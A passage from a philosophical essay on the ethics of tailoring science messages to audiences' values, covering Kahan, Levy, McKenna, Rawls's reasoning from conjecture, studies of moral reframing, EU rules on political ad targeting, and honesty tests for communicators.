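
Kahan's theory also creates a difficulty for his defense. Davies, in *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, points out that if people form beliefs to keep their place in a group, fitting evidence to their values does nothing to reduce that tendency. It only uses the same tendency to lead them to the scientific consensus. The firm owner would still believe what suits her group, and the journalist would be taking advantage of that.

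### Frames that carry reasons

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2017) argues that not all nudges bypass reason. He defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is choosing a messenger. People who can't check a claim look for signs that the speaker is reliable and means them well. Even children prefer to learn from people who have been right before, and they distrust people who have shown ill will.

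Levy counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it reliably leads to better judgments, even when people aren't conscious of it. He thinks the habit of weighing sources does this. A speaker who shares the firm owner's values has less reason to exploit her, and a Republican who defends climate science against his own political interest probably has strong evidence. A communicator who chooses such a speaker therefore gives the firm owner a reason to believe the claim.

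Levy's argument doesn't apply to every friendly messenger. Swindlers often target members of their own church because shared faith makes people trust them. Shared values are some evidence that a speaker means well, but little evidence of whether he understands the atmosphere.

Levy also drew on research showing a backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief can make people more convinced of it, but Coppock's later experiments found that people usually move toward the evidence. In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to a critic, Levy (2017) says that the backfire effect only illustrates the problem. His argument relies on broader evidence that people resist facts they dislike.

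Levy accepts that some nudges bypass reason, even when they happen to lead people to the truth. A mental process might have evolved to give many false alarms because a needless scare used to do little harm, while missing a real danger did a lot. Such a process doesn't reliably track the truth, so an appeal to it isn't an appeal to reason. Disgust may be an example. If so, Levy's defense doesn't cover the pictures of garbage and contaminated water that accompanied Feinberg and Willer's purity message.

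In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy goes further and argues that well-designed nudges in general give people reasons. For example, an employer who automatically enrolls new staff in a pension is implicitly recommending it, and staff who have reason to trust the employer have reason to follow the recommendation. McKenna accepts this example but doubts that all nudges work this way. Some urinals have a picture of a fly to improve men's aim, but the picture doesn't give them a reason to care about keeping the floor clean.

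### Can a remedy be a reason?

Geoengineering looks more like the fly than the pension, because a remedy is not evidence that the problem exists. But Davies suggests that it could reasonably affect what people say about the evidence, because how much proof we need before we say that we know something may depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. If a colleague's hat is missing from the hat stand, that is enough to conclude that he is out when you only want to invite him to lunch, but not when his father is dying and this is his last chance to say goodbye.

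Some invented numbers show how this applies to climate change. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would leave a reader 40 points worse off than acting on it, whatever the remedy. Acting on a false alarm would cost her the price of the remedy. She should act only if the danger is probable enough for the expected benefit to exceed the expected waste:

| Remedy, as the reader understands it | Cost if it's a false alarm | Probability of danger needed to justify acting |
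|---|---|---|
| Limits on emissions | 60 | 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60% |
| Geoengineering, honestly described | 30 | 30 ÷ (30 + 40) = 43% |
| Geoengineering, exaggerated | 5 | 5 ÷ (5 + 40) = 11% |

A reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of serious danger can reasonably say that the evidence doesn't justify emissions limits but, after reading the honest article, that it does justify geoengineering. Nobody has manipulated her. A reader who puts the chance at 30 percent would change her answer only after reading the exaggerated article, because the journalist misled her about the cost.

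Neither reader has learned anything new about how likely the danger is, so those probabilities should stay at 50 and 30 percent. If the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment really changed their estimate of future temperatures because they preferred the policy, Davies's explanation can't justify that change. The explanation applies better to the questions in Kahan's experiment about whether the study was convincing and whether policymakers should wait for more research.

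### Persuading people for their own good

Even if a matched message gives someone good reasons, it may be wrong to send it. McKenna borrows an example from the philosopher George Tsai. A father whose daughter is thinking of studying philosophy bombards her with arguments for going to law school instead. The arguments may all be good, and it might be rational for her to accept them. But he is her father, and his insistence makes it harder for her to think the decision through herself. McKenna adds the case of a doctor who keeps pressing a patient to use a device without knowing what it's like to live with.

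Nobody in these examples uses a frame or a mental shortcut, so disrespect isn't unique to value matching. The examples also show why a defender of matching must do more than prove that the listener responds rationally. A tactful journalist leaves the firm owner more room to think than the father leaves his daughter, because the owner can put the newspaper down.

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with someone's inquiries, without her consent, in order to improve her beliefs. A standard example is a judge who keeps hearsay from a jury. The honest article isn't obviously paternalistic, because it hides nothing and leaves the firm owner free to look further. It would be if the journalist cut the warning about war for fear that it would distract her from a sound study. The owner, who will have to vote on both climate and geoengineering, might then be right about the first and wrong about the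 second. In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) asks whether even giving reasons can be wrong in the way paternalism is.

McKenna, in *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, considers whether "science marketing", his term for framing and the choice of messengers, damages people's ability to make up their own minds. Evan Riley makes the strongest argument that it does. He objects to the widespread use of nudges because people learn to think critically through practice, and those who are constantly nudged get less of it. McKenna replies that interfering with one decision doesn't destroy the ability to decide, and that science marketers want to use their methods on only a few issues, such as climate change, where people aren't considering sound evidence.

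But people receive messages from more than one campaign. A climate group, a health department, two political parties and a bank may each send the firm owner a few matched messages and consider their own use moderate. Together, these messages could amount to the constant nudging that Riley objects to, though nobody planned it. Language models make this more likely because they make such messages cheap to produce.

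Another critic, Daniella Meehan, compares nudging to putting bubble wrap around a vase, which makes the vase less likely to break but no less fragile. A closed-minded person nudged toward better newspapers is still closed-minded. McKenna answers that people can become open-minded by first behaving as if they were. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that matched messages have this effect. He also says that a democracy may need only the short-term result, because it can't base policy on science that much of the public rejects. That is a reasonable political aim, but settling for it would mean giving up Kahan's aim of open-minded consideration.

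McKenna leaves open whether marketing is legitimate when nobody has consented to it. He assumes that asking for consent would stop the methods from working. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since Carrella and colleagues found that telling people about microtargeting didn't remove the advantage of matched ads.

All of this assumes that the audience is biased. Davies argues that if people disagree only because they started with different beliefs, treating them as unable to see their real reasons for disagreeing wrongs them. He gives the example of someone who hears that "vaccines work" and thinks this means they prevent infection. She rejects the claim because she knows vaccinated people who caught Covid, but the speaker meant only that vaccines keep people out of hospital. Answering her with a message about patriotism would be condescending. She needs a clearer statement, and a communicator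 would find that out by asking what she thinks the claim means.

### Arguing from values you don't hold

An atheist who wants an evangelical church to support clean energy could argue from the book of Genesis that God gave humans the earth to look after. She could pretend to believe this, avoid mentioning her own views, or say that she isn't religious but thinks the church's faith supports her conclusion.

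The political philosopher John Rawls discussed arguments of this kind in a 1997 essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. He thought that citizens should settle basic political questions with public reasons, which people of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. Some citizens think that their religion forbids this. Rawls suggested "reasoning from conjecture", in which an outsider argues from what she believes is the other person's doctrine and tries to show him that it allows or supports a commitment to public reason. He required her to be sincere and not manipulative, to explain what she is doing, and to say openly that she doesn't hold the premises herself.

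Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, develops Rawls's idea and defends it against three objections. One is that arguing from someone else's beliefs is insincere. Rawls's conditions seem to answer this objection, because an atheist who says she is an atheist isn't deceiving anyone about what she believes.

The other objections are that such arguments are cultural imperialism, and that an outsider lacks the authority to interpret another person's beliefs. An evangelical might fairly ask what gives an atheist the right to explain Genesis to him. The atheist could reply that she is offering an interpretation for him to accept or correct, and that outsiders sometimes know a text well. This reply is more convincing in a conversation than in an advertisement, where he can't correct her. It also requires her to know which beliefs he holds.

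Rawls wanted to show people that their own beliefs allowed them to cooperate with others. His purpose was narrower than that of most moral reframers, who want support for a particular policy, but his conditions apply easily to them too. The atheist can appeal to Genesis without believing in God, but only if she believes that someone who accepts Genesis has good reason to support clean energy. An environmentalist fails this condition if she tells libertarians that a carbon tax will make them freer but privately thinks it will restrict them for good reason, even if she says she isn't a libertarian.

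Moral reframing experiments usually don't tell readers that the writer doesn't share the values she appeals to. If conservatives assumed that Feinberg and Willer's purity message came from a fellow conservative, its effect depended partly on a false impression that Rawls's conditions would correct. An experimenter could measure how much of the effect depended on that impression by adding a sentence in which the writer says she is a liberal.

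### Would people do it?

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied how people feel about using someone else's values. In 2022 they asked 249 American liberals to imagine running an environmental workshop for local conservatives. Each participant chose between two opening messages of about the same length, one using language about care and compassion and the other using patriotic language about loyalty, authority and purity.

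Seventy-three percent of participants chose the patriotic message, and they tended to do so because they thought it would work. Participants rated the reasons for their choice on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for effectiveness was associated with 39 percent lower odds of having picked the liberal message, and each extra point for being true to their own beliefs with 53 percent higher odds.

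The people who chose the patriotic message didn't seem to feel very guilty. They rated positive feelings, such as sincerity, at 3.09 out of 5, and thought they would have felt slightly better using the liberal message, at 3.27. Those who refused the patriotic message reported a bigger difference, with 3.75 for the liberal message and 3.17 for the patriotic one. Both groups rated negative feelings, such as feeling dishonest, close to the minimum.

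The ratings suggest that people refused for reasons of integrity, but their written comments are more mixed. Only 26 of the 67 who refused left comments, and most complained that the patriotic message's tone was pushy or confrontational. Some thought this would put conservatives off, which is a worry about effectiveness. One person, though, admitted that the patriotic message might work better in some communities but found it "too disingenuous".

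The liberal message also blamed "greedy corporations", and many participants said they avoided it for that reason. They may have cared more about not insulting their audience than about appealing to its values. The study was also hypothetical, so no participant had to talk to neighbors about patriotism.

People can appeal to another group's values sincerely, but they can also do so without respecting the group. One participant who chose the patriotic message wrote that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". Another chose it because conservatives, in this person's opinion, have no compassion or love for the environment. Although both chose the same message for the same audience, only the first could comfortably have told that audience why.

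In a similar exercise by Feinberg and Willer, 80 percent of the liberals and 94 percent of the conservatives who thought a reframed message was more persuasive said they would use it. Those willing to use it made up about half of all the liberals and 80 percent of all the conservatives. This suggests conservatives may have fewer qualms, but the two groups read about different issues.

### Different messages for different audiences

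A campaign to protect a wetland might tell hunters that it shelters ducks and tell parents in the nearby city that it filters their drinking water. If both claims are true, neither group would have reason to feel cheated if it saw the other's leaflet. But suppose a campaign tells individualists that a carbon tax will shrink the government because other taxes will fall, and tells egalitarians that the same money will pay for new public services. These claims can't both be true, and the campaign depends on the groups not comparing leaflets.

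A campaign can also mislead without contradicting itself. It could send the firm owner an article about how cheap geoengineering is and her egalitarian neighbor one about how dangerous it is. Each article might be accurate, but neither reader would learn enough to judge the policy. They would also find it harder to discuss, because each would know facts the other didn't. The honest article avoids this by giving both the price and the risks, so the journalist could send it to either of them. The owner would realize the exaggerated article was misleading once she saw a fuller account.

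Matching also works for people selling something harmful. In 1929 the publicist Edward Bernays, working for the American Tobacco Company, arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade. He promoted their cigarettes as "torches of freedom", linking a dangerous product to a value that many women held for good reason.

Levy replies to this kind of worry that deception is wrong whatever the technique, and that liars can use ordinary arguments too. That's true, but some techniques give listeners more protection than others. Listeners who respond to the strength of an argument will, on average, be harder to convince of a false claim than of a true one, but they don't have this protection when they respond instead to whether a remedy suits them.

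### May a government do it?

In the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, Kahan and Sunstein argued over how governments should treat the public's fears. Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues reviewed Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* and objected to his plan to insulate expert regulators from the public. They argued that if fears of guns or nuclear power express people's values, experts who treat these fears as miscalculations overrule those values, perhaps without realizing it. Sunstein replied that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but has no duty to act on their factual mistakes.

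Sunstein's distinction is right in principle. If egalitarians overestimate the danger of a vaccine because they distrust drug companies, the government shouldn't ban the vaccine, though it might regulate the companies. But officials have to decide which beliefs are mistakes, and they have values too. Kahan's approach leaves more of the decision to the public, but it also requires officials to choose which meanings to attach to the evidence. A government that already plans to build nuclear plants could present every climate study alongside its plans, and it would be hard to tell whether it was helping people consider the science or promoting its policy.

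Governments have more reason for restraint than newspapers, because citizens pay for official messages whether they like them or not and can't easily switch to another health department. Thaler and Sunstein accept a limit based on Rawls's idea of publicity, which is that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. A health department could easily defend asking religious doctors to speak in churches about a vaccine, but it would struggle to defend a secret program that scored citizens on how much they value authority and purity and sent them different accounts of the side effects.

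Officials can also change behavior without changing minds. Michigan began requiring parents who wanted to exempt a child from vaccination to attend an educational session and use an official form. McKenna reports that exemptions fell by 39 percent statewide. Some parents may have learned something at the sessions, while others may only have wanted to avoid the trip. Their reasons hardly matter if the government's aim is a vaccinated population, but a government that wants citizens to judge evidence for themselves can't count the whole decline as a success.

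### How much should scientists disclose?

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, has argued that scientists who speak to the public don't always have to be fully open. As McKenna describes his view, scientists should report only claims that are well established by the standards of their field, but they may leave out complications, or give a more precise figure than the evidence supports, if a fuller account would lead people to ignore a conclusion they have good reason to believe.

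McKenna objects that the argument depends on the consequences, so even if it justifies some concealment about climate change, it doesn't justify it for issues where less is at stake. McKenna also argues that concealment may defeat its own purpose. In John's own analysis, people who reject science often suspect that scientists make claims to serve their own interests. If these people discover that scientists hid an uncertainty, they have a good reason to be suspicious next time. McKenna thinks this happened during the Covid pandemic, when a perceived lack of openness helped spread the idea that politics was behind public health advice.

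Hiding uncertainty can do more harm than good even if exposure is unlikely. Suppose hiding it persuades 3 more people in every hundred, but exposure would later lose the trust of 20. The expected loss is then greater than the gain if the chance of exposure is above 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent. These numbers are invented, but most messages in the large experiments had effects of only a few points, so there is little to gain from hiding uncertainty.

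Even John's view wouldn't allow the exaggerated geoengineering article, because no field of science has established that geoengineering will spare businesses the cost of regulation. But his view might allow a journalist to leave the climate study's uncertainties out of her account. That omission matters because readers who don't know how uncertain a study is can't judge it well, however open-minded they have become.

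### Regulating political targeting

The European Union has turned some of these concerns into law. Its regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence a vote or a law, as well as ads from parties and candidates. Each ad must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and shows whether the ad was targeted. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs, even with consent.

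These rules would make much value matching difficult. Kahan's worldview questions are close to questions about political opinions, so an advertiser probably couldn't use the answers to choose ads for individuals. An advertiser could still place an ad about hunting and wetlands in a hunting magazine, because that requires no personal data. The regulation also provides for a public repository of online political ads, which should help journalists and rival campaigns find out whether a sponsor is telling different groups incompatible things.

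Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply with the law, a decision that affects honest campaigners as much as dishonest ones. The law also doesn't require a frame to be accurate, so an exaggerated article about geoengineering could meet every requirement on labels and consent.

### Tests a communicator can use

A communicator can check that everything in her message is accurate, including what she says about the remedy. She can also ask whether she would be willing to tell her audience why she chose this frame or speaker, and to show each group what she sent the others. If she argues from a value she doesn't hold, she should at least believe that it supports her conclusion. The honest geoengineering article passes all these tests if the journalist is willing to explain why she mentioned geoengineering, but the exaggerated article fails the test of accuracy.

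The tests sometimes conflict. Telling readers that an article was written with conservatives in mind is transparent, but the political label itself may lead them to argue against the article. A reasonable compromise is to explain the choice to anyone who asks, and to include the explanation in the article when readers would otherwise be misled about who is speaking.

A full account of geoengineering can defeat the purpose of the frame, because it includes global agreements and possible taxes, which may bring back the threat the journalist hoped to remove. She can leave out minor details, as every journalist does. But if the remedy appeals to the firm owner only when he or she doesn't know its main drawbacks, the journalist should leave the remedy out and report the study alone.

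Respect for the listener may also conflict with effectiveness. An appeal to purity or patriotism might win more support than a practical argument on some issues, though it can also make people less willing to compromise. A campaigner facing an urgent danger could think the extra support justifies that harm. But she would need good evidence that the appeal works better, and for most matched messages the advantage is small or uncertain. That is a weak reason to use a message she wouldn't want to explain to the people who receive it.
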